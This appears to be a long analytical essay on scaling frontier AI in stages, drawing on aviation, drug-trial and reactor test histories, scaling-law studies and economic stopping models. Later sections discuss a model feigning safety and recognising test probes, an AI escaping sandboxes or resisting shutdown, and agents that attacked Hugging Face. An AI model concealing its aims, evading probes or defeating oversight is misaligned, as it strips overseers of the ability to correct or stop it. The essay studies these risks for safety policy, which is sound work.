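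Exelon repaired the dryer, but it broke again in 2003. Unit 1's dryer also broke that year, and workers never found a piece that had broken off. The dryer has no direct safety function, but loose metal can damage parts that do.

The faster steam was blowing across the openings of short pipes that led to safety valves, making them resonate like a bottle when someone blows across its neck. Such resonance can grow suddenly when the flow reaches the right speed, so measurements at lower power may give little warning. The resonance shook the steel dryer about 150 times a second, or 13 million times a day, and cracks grew until the dryer broke about three months after the power increase.

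Exelon had no instruments on the dryer when it raised the power. Even with a hold at each step, a few days of normal readings elsewhere in the plant could not have ruled out damage that took months to develop. As with the repeated doses in Rennes, the danger depended on both how high the new power level was and how long the plant ran at it.

Exelon installed stronger dryers in 2005 and put sensors on one of them, but the vibration later damaged relief valves. In 2006 the company added side pipes that moved the resonance away from the normal steam speed. Meanwhile, the NRC became stricter with other plants. When Vermont Yankee raised its power by 20 percent in 2006, the operator had to stop at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the original level, compare vibration in the steam pipes with preset limits, and send the results to the NRC. It could not continue until 96 hours after the NRC confirmed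 receiving them.

### The three practices side by side

In each of these failures, the company or its contractor decided when to take the next step, even where a regulator had approved the plan. The Vermont Yankee rule gave the regulator time to object at each step, but neither the 2007 nor the 2017 European guidance gives regulators that time for ordinary dose increases within an approved plan.

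| | Aircraft | Drugs | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Well-understood, low-risk flight conditions | A small fraction of the dose that animals tolerated, or the lowest active dose | Fuel loading, then less than 5% power |
| Increment | A slightly higher speed or more demanding manoeuvre | The next planned dose, often no more than double | Plateaus, typically 25, 50, 75 and 100% |
| Main measurement | Damping, angle of attack | Side effects, drug levels in the blood | Neutron counts, heat distribution, vibration |
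| Basis for the next step | Extrapolated trend and calculation | Cohort results, sometimes with a model | Match with predictions, and a projection to the next plateau |
| Stopping rule | An agreed limit, an unexplained result or loss of critical data | One serious reaction, or two severe ones, in a cohort of healthy volunteers | An unexpected count or a result outside preset limits |
| Who decides | The manufacturer in development; the FAA must accept the risk plan for certification flights | The sponsor and trial doctors, within a plan that regulators approved | The operator, under an NRC licence and inspection |
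| Failure | G650, 2011: four deaths | TGN1412, 2006: six critically ill; BIA 10-2474, 2016: one death | Quad Cities, 2002–2003: repeated dryer damage |
| What went wrong | Engineers trusted the predicted stall angle over two earlier stalls | Animals misled researchers in 2006; in 2016 the dose rose too far and continued after the first illness | Nobody measured vibration on the dryer, and cracks took months to grow |
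| Change afterwards | Tests stop until engineers explain an anomaly | Lower starting doses, spaced dosing, dose ceilings and firmer stopping rules | Vibration limits and longer holds during power increases |

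## What a safe step says about the next one

The accidents in aircraft, drug and reactor testing suggest five conditions under which raising speed, dose or power in steps protects people:

- The system changes smoothly between steps, so the latest results are a guide to the next one. The resonance at Quad Cities broke this condition.
- Something measurable moves before the failure, as damping falls before flutter begins.
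- Somebody predicts each result and stops if the result differs, which Gulfstream failed to do.
- A failed step does limited harm, as when doctors dose one volunteer before the others.
- Somebody other than the programme's owner can stop it, as the NRC could at Vermont Yankee.

### Whether abilities grow smoothly

Language models get steadily better at predicting the next piece of text as developers add compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds this pattern even in models with a few million parameters, if researchers tune them rigorously and extrapolate carefully.

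Particular abilities are harder to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a dispute over whether some abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that they do, and Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump may come from how researchers score the task. Suppose a task has 20 parts and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each part rises from 80 to 90, 95 and then 99 percent, its chance of completing the task rises from 1 to 12, 36 and then 82 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly if researchers count only completed tasks, even though accuracy on the parts improved steadily.

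Schaeffer's reply gives developers a reason to measure performance on each part of a task, but it doesn't show that danger grows smoothly. Danger usually depends on completing the whole task, because a weapon with one failed part may not work.

The best evidence for smoothness comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted the curve

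−log Q = A / C^α

to a range of smaller models, where Q is accuracy on a benchmark, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for that benchmark. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks the predictions missed by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the worst, a set of school mathematics problems. The fourfold increase between tests in Anthropic's 2023 policy is well within that range. But the researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so the curve extends a trend that has already started. It can't predict an ability that all the smaller models lack.

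Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, jumped, or got worse with scale. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern for the same task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to extrapolate results. Its predictions were off by 1.99 points on average across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, so some of the irregularity is predictable, though not with one simple formula.

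Frontier developers also change their training recipe between models, adding new data and more reinforcement learning. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training leads to large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute. A fourfold step in compute may therefore produce a small gain in ability or a very large one, and a developer should treat a major change of recipe as a separate step.

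Even repeating the same training recipe can give different results. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models in five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did, and those that did learned it abruptly and at very different times. If dangerous abilities in frontier models behave the same way, one safe run doesn't show that a second run of the same size would be safe. Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities do behave this way, and the largest model in the study had only 410 million parameters.

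### Warnings and predictions

Monitoring a model's internal workings may make it possible to predict a new ability earlier than monitoring its behaviour. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models and tracked a simple internal mechanism that they need in order to copy repeated text. The mechanism appeared about 975 training steps before the ability, a lead of roughly 15 percent of the run. A warning based on the model's prediction error came only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already emerging.

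Howe also tried to make the warning fail. In an artificial language where the mechanism was useful for something else, the mechanism still appeared in all ten models that he had prevented from learning to copy. Requiring a second signal removed these false alarms. In separate experiments, alarms tuned to one training method gave no useful notice when the method changed, which is a serious limitation for companies that keep changing their methods. The work is a preprint by a single author, on an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes a chance of early warning where a mechanism forms before the ability it supports, but for most dangerous abilities nobody knows what mechanism to look for.

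Forecasting benchmark scores does not require such knowledge. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict a measure of general ability, then used that measure to predict scores. On past frontier models, their two best methods had typical errors of 8 to 10 percentage points. They forecast that by January 2026, agents would solve 54 percent of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with simple tools, and 87 percent with the best available tools. For Cybench, a test of cyberattack skills, the figures were 55 and 66 percent.

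These are dated predictions that anyone can check, as in a flight test. But the 33-point difference between the two software forecasts comes entirely from elicitation, and it is several times larger than the typical error. A developer has to set the tools and effort in advance, or it can explain away almost any surprise. It also needs a rule for what to do when the forecast is wrong. The triggers in the companies' frameworks are mostly levels of ability, so a model could improve much faster than expected without setting one off.

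*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much older models help people with harmful tasks, then fitting a formula that predicts this help from benchmark scores. Researchers would apply the formula to a new model first, and run slow trials with human participants only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a preset line. The spot checks matter most when a new model scores far above the older ones, because the formula is then extrapolating.

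### Limited harm and outside control

Failed steps in AI have so far done limited harm, partly because OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Publishing a model's weights removes that safeguard, and a model that could resist shutdown would remove it too.

The US government's order against Fable 5 shows that outsiders can stop a frontier model. But that order came after the release, whereas the NRC made Vermont Yankee wait before every increase in power. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic have no such power to delay the next step.

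### Aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models for AI

Anthropic's safety levels and the grading criteria of Stelling and colleagues both rest on comparisons with older safety-critical fields.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that holding AI to the standards of nuclear and drug regulation can be too demanding. Nuclear regulators assess a specific set of accidents that could damage the reactor core, and drug regulators look at effects on predefined health indicators. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and a mature understanding of them could take decades. He would rather have companies publish rough commitments early and revise them often, much as they do with products.

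The contrast with drugs is weaker than he suggests, because researchers also use early trials to look for side effects that nobody predicted. His approach also has a drawback, because a company that frequently revises its rules can loosen a limit just as a model approaches it.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that regulators in older industries routinely license systems that don't exist yet, such as a new design of a familiar kind, using evidence from earlier designs, tests of components and mature theory. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would have neither predecessors nor a mature theory. The next frontier model arguably falls between these cases, since it has predecessors but nobody has a reliable theory of how it will differ from them. Barrett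 and colleagues recommend gradual deployment to increase understanding. They also warn that aviation became reliable through an enormous investment in theory, layered defences and organisational culture, which a developer does not acquire by copying the practice of moving in steps.

### Eight safe steps and two conclusions

Suppose a developer plans ten scaling steps and has taken eight without a disaster. How dangerous is the ninth?

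Assume first that danger begins at one of the ten steps, each equally likely. After k safe steps, 10 − k possible steps remain, so the chance that danger begins at the next one is 1/(10 − k).

Now assume instead that every step carries the same risk r, which nobody knows. Before the first step, the developer considers every value of r from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). A run of k safe steps has probability (1 − r)^k, which makes high values of r less believable. The estimated risk of the next step is

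∫ r(1 − r)^k dr / ∫ (1 − r)^k dr = 1/(k + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

| Safe steps so far | Risk of the next step if danger begins at an unknown point | Risk of the next step if every step has the same unknown risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 1/10 |

After the same eight safe steps, the ninth has about a one-in-two risk on one assumption and is fairly safe on the other. The different starting points don't explain this gap. If the developer began with an average estimate of 1/10 for the constant risk (a prior that favours low values), eight safe steps would still reduce it to 1/18.

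Environmental economists use both assumptions. *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes* (Liski and Salanié, 2019) describes models in which pollution causes a catastrophe once it passes an unknown level, so every level already reached without one is known to be safe. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) applied this idea to climate policy and found that possible tipping points lower optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. In other models that Liski and Salanié discuss, the planner starts unsure how often catastrophes occur and grows more optimistic as time passes without one.

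When the danger point is unknown, a safe step doesn't always make the next one riskier. Liski and Salanié assume that the risk of reaching the point never falls as the planner goes further. If there is a 50 percent chance that no danger lies within the ten steps, the risk rises only from 5 percent at the first step to 8.3 percent at the ninth. If the steps continue indefinitely and each is 10 percent less likely to contain the point than the one before, the risk stays at 10 percent. Anyone who argues that a long safe record makes the next step more dangerous therefore needs a reason to think the danger is fairly close.

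A developer can't tell from the record alone which assumption is right. Eight safe steps have a probability of 1/5 under the unknown danger point and 1/9 under the uniform prior. A developer that initially gave the two assumptions equal weight would now give the first a probability of 64 percent, and the combined risk of the ninth step would be 36 percent.

Harm may also appear late. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater who moves away from the shore over thinning ice, which may crack some time before it breaks. Suppose the harm from a dangerous step has an even chance of appearing before the next step is due and, if it hasn't appeared by then, an even chance in each later interval of the same length. After eight steps with no visible harm, the chance that the developer has already passed the danger point is about one in three. If the developer waits three more intervals before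 the ninth step and still sees no harm, that chance falls to 6 percent. But the chance that the ninth step reaches the danger point rises to 47 percent, because waiting reveals more about the steps already taken than about the next one.

### Misuse, loss of control and accidents

The idea of an unknown danger point fits misuse capability fairly well. In his proposal for tripwires, Karnofsky assumes such a point exists, and the fact that weaker models stayed below it doesn't make a stronger one safer. But the developer can measure related abilities to get some idea of how close a model is to that point. Harm may also come late, because an attacker may take months to use what a model taught him.

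Accidents in testing are closer to a repeated risk, because a developer runs many thousands of tests and any of them may go wrong. Makers of autonomous vehicles have a method for this situation called "confidence bootstrapping", described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). A company limits risk at first and uses each period of safe driving to support a longer one, with deliberately cautious estimates throughout.

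Showing that a failure rate is low can take a very large number of safe trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 percent confidence in a limit means a clean record would have at most a 5 percent chance if the true failure rate were above that limit. Reaching this confidence for a limit of r takes about 3/r trials without a failure, or 30,000 trials for a limit of one in 10,000. At the same confidence level, eight safe scaling steps would rule out only risks above 31 percent per step. *CUBICS* (2026) describes proving safety by mileage alone as impractical for the rarest catastrophes.

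The estimate is also specific to the system that produced it. Some of the vehicle researchers apply evidence from one version of the software to the next by assuming the new version is an improvement. An AI developer can't safely assume this, because a stronger model may be better both at its work and at breaking out of a sandbox.

People disagree most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with current techniques would be fatal. In Barrett and colleagues' account of the argument, the first lethal failure is final, and a misaligned system conceals its aims until people have lost control. This danger point comes with no usable warning, so a record of safe steps gives almost no reason to expect the next one to be safe. Barrett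 and colleagues suspect that nobody could dismiss all the serious objections to the argument, and note that it leaves out the possibility of safer training methods.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises one of the book's central arguments by pointing out that today's models often behave well in new situations even if their motives are alien to us. He finds it plausible that more powerful models could do the same. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. On this view, past good behaviour is evidence about the next model. The objection to staged scaling is that a capable AI, unlike an image classifier, might choose when to make its mistakes.

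### Good behaviour at low stakes

A model with harmful goals has little reason to act on them while people can easily stop it. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay by Carlsmith, calls the underlying problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need a model to refuse catastrophic actions in situations where failure would be intolerable, and they have to infer whether it will from how it behaves in situations where failure is tolerable.

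Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is only pretending to be safe. If it would behave well in every ordinary test whether or not it was pretending, good behaviour in those tests leaves the chance at 10 percent, however many steps the developer takes.

The developer can design stages to test for pretence by giving the model what seems to be a real opportunity to do harm undetected. Suppose each probe has a 30 percent chance of exposing a pretender. If the probes' chances of working are independent, eight clean results reduce the 10 percent chance of pretence to 0.6 percent. But if a model that recognises one probe would recognise them all, they reduce it only to 7.2 percent. Clean results from eight versions of the same probe are therefore much weaker evidence than clean results from eight different ones. A new model may also recognise probes that worked on its predecessor.

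Other safeguards work even if the model is pretending. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code. The company examines the code the agent produces and puts physical limits on the robots, so its protection doesn't depend on an accurate test of the agent's abilities or motives. A frontier developer can similarly give a model more access only as the developer strengthens the monitoring and isolation around it. The developer also has to test those controls at each stage, because a stronger model may defeat controls that contained its predecessor.

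## Stopping rules when scaling itself teaches

A developer at a hold point can take the next step, stay where it is, or give up the step for good. Optimal stopping theory is a way to compare these choices when the developer expects to learn more later. The developer's situation, called the state, consists here of the capability level l it has reached and the probability p that the next step is dangerous.

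### Working backwards from the last decision

Let V_t(l, p) be the value of being in that state at date t, provided the developer chooses well from then on. It satisfies

V_t(l, p) = max{ 0, −c + E[V_{t+1}(l, p′)], G(l, p) + E[V_{t+1}(l + 1, p″)] }.

Stopping for good is worth 0. Holding costs c and leaves the developer at the same level, with a new belief p′ after a year of research. Scaling brings an expected gain or loss G and moves the developer up one level, with a belief p″ that reflects what happened there. V appears on both sides of this Bellman equation, so the developer needs to know what next year's choices are worth to value today's. If there is a last date, the developer can start there and work backwards.

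Suppose the developer has one step left and three yearly opportunities to take it. As in the earlier examples, the step brings 10 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous. Each year of waiting loses 1, whether or not the step is safe. If the step is dangerous, each year of research has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and the research never raises a false alarm.

At the third decision there is no time left to hold. The step is worth 10(1 − p) − 200p, or 10 − 210p, so the developer should take it if p is below 4.8 percent.

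At the second decision, scaling is again worth 10 − 210p. A developer that holds loses 1 and then takes the step unless research has found danger, so holding is worth −1 + 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 9 − 110p. Holding is better than scaling when p is above 1 percent, and its value is positive when p is below 8.2 percent.

At the first decision, the developer can also plan to hold for up to two years. It would hold for the second year only if the first year's research finds nothing, so this plan is worth 8 − 59.5p, which is positive when p is below 13.4 percent.

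| Decision | Scale if p is | Hold if p is | Stop for good if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 13.4% | Above 13.4% |
| Second | Below 1.0% | 1.0% to 8.2% | Above 8.2% |
| Third | Below 4.8% | – | Above 4.8% |

A developer whose belief starts at 4 percent should hold. If research finds nothing in the first year, its belief falls to 2.0 percent and it holds again. If research still finds nothing after two years, its belief falls to 1.0 percent and it takes the step. This plan is worth 5.6, compared with 1.6 for scaling immediately. A developer that takes any step with a positive expected value ignores its option to wait and decide later.

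Holding has this value because levels can only rise. A developer at the lower level can scale if the news is good and stay put if it is bad, but one that has already scaled cannot usefully respond to bad news. If developers could return to the lower level before any harm was done, they would scale immediately and go back whenever research found danger.

### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling

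In this example the developer learned only by waiting, which delayed the gains. It might instead learn by scaling, which brings the gains sooner but risks reaching a dangerous level before discovering the danger. Two economic models of AI adoption each allow for one of these kinds of learning, and they lead to nearly opposite advice.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy of many sectors that can each replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back. Society learns about this risk over time, and the speed of learning doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted. As long as no disaster happens, the odds of one shrink by a constant proportion each year.

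In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best policy is to adopt it first in the sectors where harm would be smallest and to reach the last sectors after about 40 years. If it grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

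In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that grows faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. They assume that harm grows with the technology's power, so a disaster does more damage when the technology has grown quickly. A short delay also loses little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result holds only if the harm is larger than what the technology produces. If the harm is smaller, faster growth speeds up adoption.

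The length of the wait depends heavily on how quickly a disaster would appear, which nobody knows for AI. If it took two years on average instead of 20, the same equations would give full adoption in 11 to 12 years rather than about 40.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that society finds out about harm only by using the technology. In the first of the model's two periods, a planner chooses what share x of the economy adopts AI. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability x, which ranges from zero with no adoption to one with full adoption. In the alternative, which Gans calls "lab learning", researchers can find the harm without adoption.

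The table applies his model to the numbers used above. Full adoption brings 10 per period if AI is safe and loses 200 per period if it is dangerous, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. In the last column, a laboratory finds three quarters of dangers between the two periods. Each entry is the best level of adoption in the first period.

| Initial chance of danger | Use teaches, adoption reversible | Use teaches, adoption permanent | Lab teaches, adoption permanent |
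|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Full | Full | Full |
| 4% | Full | 61% | None until the lab reports |
| 5% | Full | 47% | None until the lab reports |
| 7% | Full | None | None until the lab reports |
| 10% | None | None | None until the lab reports |
| 20% | None | None | None in either period |

Without any learning, the planner would adopt fully below 4.8 percent and not at all above it. If use teaches and adoption is reversible, the limit rises to 8.7 percent. At 7 percent, for example, the first period loses 4.7 on average, but the planner then knows whether AI is safe, and the chance of a good second period is worth 8.4. If adoption is permanent, even a planner who thinks AI is probably worthwhile often holds part of it back, and the limit for any adoption is 5.7 percent. (The formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript would put these limits at 9.5 and 6.9 percent, but its own payoff expressions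 give the lower figures.)

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the work on Economic Policy's website, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head". That is accurate only when adoption is reversible. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which have precedents and which a government can respond to afterwards. In his reversible case, a planner who discovers that AI is harmful stops using it and the harm stops too, whereas a released pathogen would keep spreading even after the planner stopped using AI.

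The two models make different assumptions about where information comes from, and the logic of each is sound given its assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might provide some information, but add that it might also increase the risk. Gans accepts that laboratories work well for products that behave much the same in the world as in a test, such as drugs and building materials. He expects them to work less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product, as students do when software can write their essays.

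For frontier AI the answer also depends on which step the developer is considering. Evaluators can test whether a model helps novices with biology before anyone releases it, so the test counts as lab learning for the decision to release. It counts as learning by scaling for the decision to train, because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. Some effects are hard to test for before release. Users' emotional attachment to GPT-4o became fully visible only after millions of people had used it. Being able to test before release favours holding a model at that stage while tests continue, at least for dangers that a test can reveal. It is a weaker reason to hold back training, and no reason if training or testing could itself cause the catastrophe.

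Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy between waiting and full adoption. A regulator first decides whether developers may release an algorithm immediately or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted trial with users. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve release or withdraw the algorithm. They find that this procedure can achieve the best outcome for society, whereas a tax on harm can't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them expects. Such a trial gives some of the information that comes from use, with a small fraction of the exposure, if the danger appears at small scale.

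### A cap on how fast the level may rise

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that chooses a technology level at each date and can never lower it. The firm's knowledge depends on both the level and the date, so it can learn by raising the level and by waiting. Some side effects may appear only after a high level has been in use for long enough. Neither a quick climb nor a long wait at a low level would reveal them.

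The technology is either good or bad, and each higher level increases the public's gain or loss accordingly. The firm's interests only partly match the public's, because it may capture an unusually large share of the gains or escape part of the harm. For example, a company might keep all the profit but bear only a tenth of the damage. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more.

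The regulator could tax the firm, but to set the right tax it would need to know how much of the harm the firm takes into account. In the last decision of the worked example, the chance of danger is 4 percent and the step is worth 1.6 to the public. If the firm bears a tenth of the harm of 200, it ignores an expected loss of 7.2, and a tax of that amount would align its interests with the public's. But if the firm bears half of the harm, the step is worth only 5.6 to it before the tax, and the same tax would stop a step that benefits the public.

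Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit instead. The regulator works out what level it would choose on each date if it controlled the technology directly, using only its own information. That level becomes the limit, and the firm may choose any level up to it without charge. The limit moves with the evidence but never falls. In the worked example, a regulator starting at 4 percent would keep the limit at the present level for two years, then raise it by one step if research had found no danger.

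Their first theorem shows that no rule gives the public a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the firm learns privately and however lopsided its interests are within the limits of the model. Part of the proof is simple. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. So the speed limit gives the best possible guarantee if it never does worse than that plan.

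A firm that always moves up to the limit follows the plan exactly, and one that stays below it must have a reason, such as bad news of its own or a wish to see more evidence first. The public cares more about the harm than the firm does, or less about the gains, so it would have held back on the same evidence, and the firm's caution can only help. Showing this is the hard part of the proof, because the firm's choice today also affects what it can learn and do later.

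The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will want to keep its own rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some replacement would do at least as well with every possible firm and better with some. They prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Suppose the regulator had instead promised a subsidy to firms that scaled right up to the limit. Once firms were below the limit, the regulator would do better to cancel the subsidy, because some of them would then stop early, which benefits the public. The theorem does not address whether a real government or company would keep to its limit under pressure.

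The theorems depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one firm and that the regulator can see its level and enforce a hard cap. No regulator now has both powers over frontier AI, and a fixed cap on training compute would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. The theorems also assume that the firm is never more cautious than the public, because a more cautious firm could decline a step that would be worthwhile for the public.

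More importantly, the guarantee covers what the regulator doesn't know about the firm, but not what it doesn't know about the technology. To solve its own Bellman equation, the regulator still needs a starting probability of danger and a value for each outcome. In the worked example, a regulator that starts at 0.5 percent will immediately raise the limit by one step. If the right probability was 5 percent, the limit now allows a step that loses 0.5 on average, when holding for two years would have been worth 5.

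Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also consider the 2023 open letter's call for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from further scaling. The version of their paper containing this judgement dates from early June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that a judgement based on the absence of significant harm so far can quickly become outdated, though it doesn't show that the 2023 pause would have been worthwhile.

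### Tipping points that give no immediate sign

In that model, a technology is either good at every level or bad at every level. If danger instead begins at an unknown tipping point, the best policy depends on how soon the damage appears.

Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, assumed that nobody knows what level of pollution would trigger a disaster. If planners ignore this risk, there is one ideal level, and they should move towards it from wherever they start. If they account for it, there is a range of levels at which they should hold. When disaster would follow the trigger at once, the present level has already proved safe, so reducing pollution gains nothing. Increasing it could trigger the disaster, and that risk may outweigh the benefit. Two countries with the same preferences might therefore be right to hold at different levels, because one has already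 tested higher levels than the other.

This reasoning fails if the damage is delayed, because a planner may cross the tipping point without noticing. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) uses the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that the planner has already crossed it, given no harm so far. Each past step adds to this probability, by an amount that shrinks as time passes without harm.

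The legacy depends on how quickly the developer scaled as well as on its current scale. Suppose each scaling step has a 5 percent chance of containing the tipping point, and harm takes two years on average to appear. Two developers have each taken five steps without seeing any harm. One took a step every month, most recently a month ago, and the other took a step every year, most recently a year ago.

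| | Monthly steps | Yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having crossed the point, before counting the quiet record | 25% | 25% |
| Chance given no harm so far | 23% | 8.6% |
| Chance after two more quiet years at the same level | 9.8% | 3.4% |

The monthly developer has the same clean record at the same level but has learned almost nothing from it. Quiet time is even weaker evidence if harm needs a minimum period to develop. Liski and Salanié assume, to keep the mathematics manageable, that harm is equally likely to arrive in any month after the crossing, so every quiet month is some evidence that no crossing has occurred. The cracks in the Quad Cities steam dryer took about three months to break it, so two quiet months there would have proved very little.

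How a planner should respond to a large legacy depends on whether going back would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare two levels: the one where the planner would stop if certain that nobody had crossed the tipping point, and the one it would want if certain that somebody had and that the catastrophe was coming.

If the damage would be much the same at any level, going back achieves little, and a planner who expects the catastrophe should collect the benefits while they last. The planner then stops at the level Q where

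marginal gain = k × [(1 − π) × h(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)].

Here π is the legacy, h(Q) is the risk of crossing the point with a little more scaling, D(Q) is the damage from a catastrophe at level Q, and D′(Q) is the extra damage from being slightly higher when the catastrophe arrives. The factor k, which is less than one, accounts for the delay. As π rises, the planner worries less about causing the catastrophe, since it is more likely to have done so already, and more about the extra damage. If D′(Q) is small, the planner goes further. In one of their simulations of an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system, a planner who puts a high value on economic activity allows 50 infections if it is certain that the collapse has not been triggered, and 110 if certain that it has.

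When the damage is much greater at higher levels, the planner should retreat if the legacy is large. In another simulation, which starts at 230 infections, the planner imposes a complete lockdown even when the legacy is small. As time passes without a collapse, it relaxes the lockdown and eventually returns to 230, but goes no higher. A larger legacy lengthens the lockdown but doesn't change the final level. A planner can therefore be right to retreat and later return to the same level, even if the only change is that more time has passed without a collapse.

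A developer that keeps its model on its own servers may be able to move staff and customers back to an older model while it watches for delayed harm. This helps with dangers from continued use, such as agents making hidden changes to software, but it doesn't help if the weights have been stolen.

The argument for going further is less convincing for AI than for the epidemic. The model includes only one catastrophe, and once it is on its way, further scaling can't set off another. But a developer that may already have helped somebody build a weapon could still cause a separate disaster by losing control of a stronger AI system. The fatalistic advice also suits a developer that wants to scale anyway, which is a reason to ask for good evidence that retreat would be useless.

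Delay also complicates the second theorem on speed limits. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* examines a cap that nobody may adjust for a fixed period. If a decision-maker knows at once when it has passed a tipping point, its best plan remains best later, and the cap is irrelevant. If it doesn't know at once, it may later want to abandon its plan.

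Guillouet and Martimort's *Acting in the Darkness* (2026) describes one source of false comfort in this situation, the "pseudo-learning effect", in which surviving one's past actions is good news about where the tipping point lies, even though nobody has investigated it. Liski and Salanié report that Guillouet and Martimort also consider later decision-makers who may be unable to observe what earlier ones did. That could easily happen at an AI company with high staff turnover, or at a regulator that sees only the current model. Either would need a dated record of every level reached and how long models ran there, because the present level and a clean history are not enough to work out the legacy.

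## When to pause if safety research lowers the danger

In the stopping problems so far, research could reveal that a step was dangerous but could not make it safer. Much safety research aims to make such steps safer. If each month of it removes some of the danger, a developer that can pause only once has to work out when a month of research would remove the most danger, and how much harm could happen while it waits.

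### How long to run a dangerous technology

The economic model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, is a useful starting point because it leaves out safety research. In the model, AI raises everyone's consumption by a share g for each year it runs, and each year also carries a probability δ of human extinction. Society runs the AI for some number of years and then switches it off for good. To keep the math simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.

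One more year of AI raises consumption by g. It also puts lives at risk, at a cost of δ × v, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Society should therefore stop when

v = g/δ.

In the US, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and the yearly risk is 1 percent. In the first year, the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, so v rises, and society should stop once it reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

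| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowly) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 (faster) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 (faster still) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the first year brings a loss of 12 percent and a gain of 10 percent, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", so the table can't guide a real decision, but it does suggest how valuable reducing the danger could be. At 2 percent, society loses nothing by pausing, because it would not use the AI anyway. Research that halved the risk would make the AI worth running for between 2.4 and 40 years.

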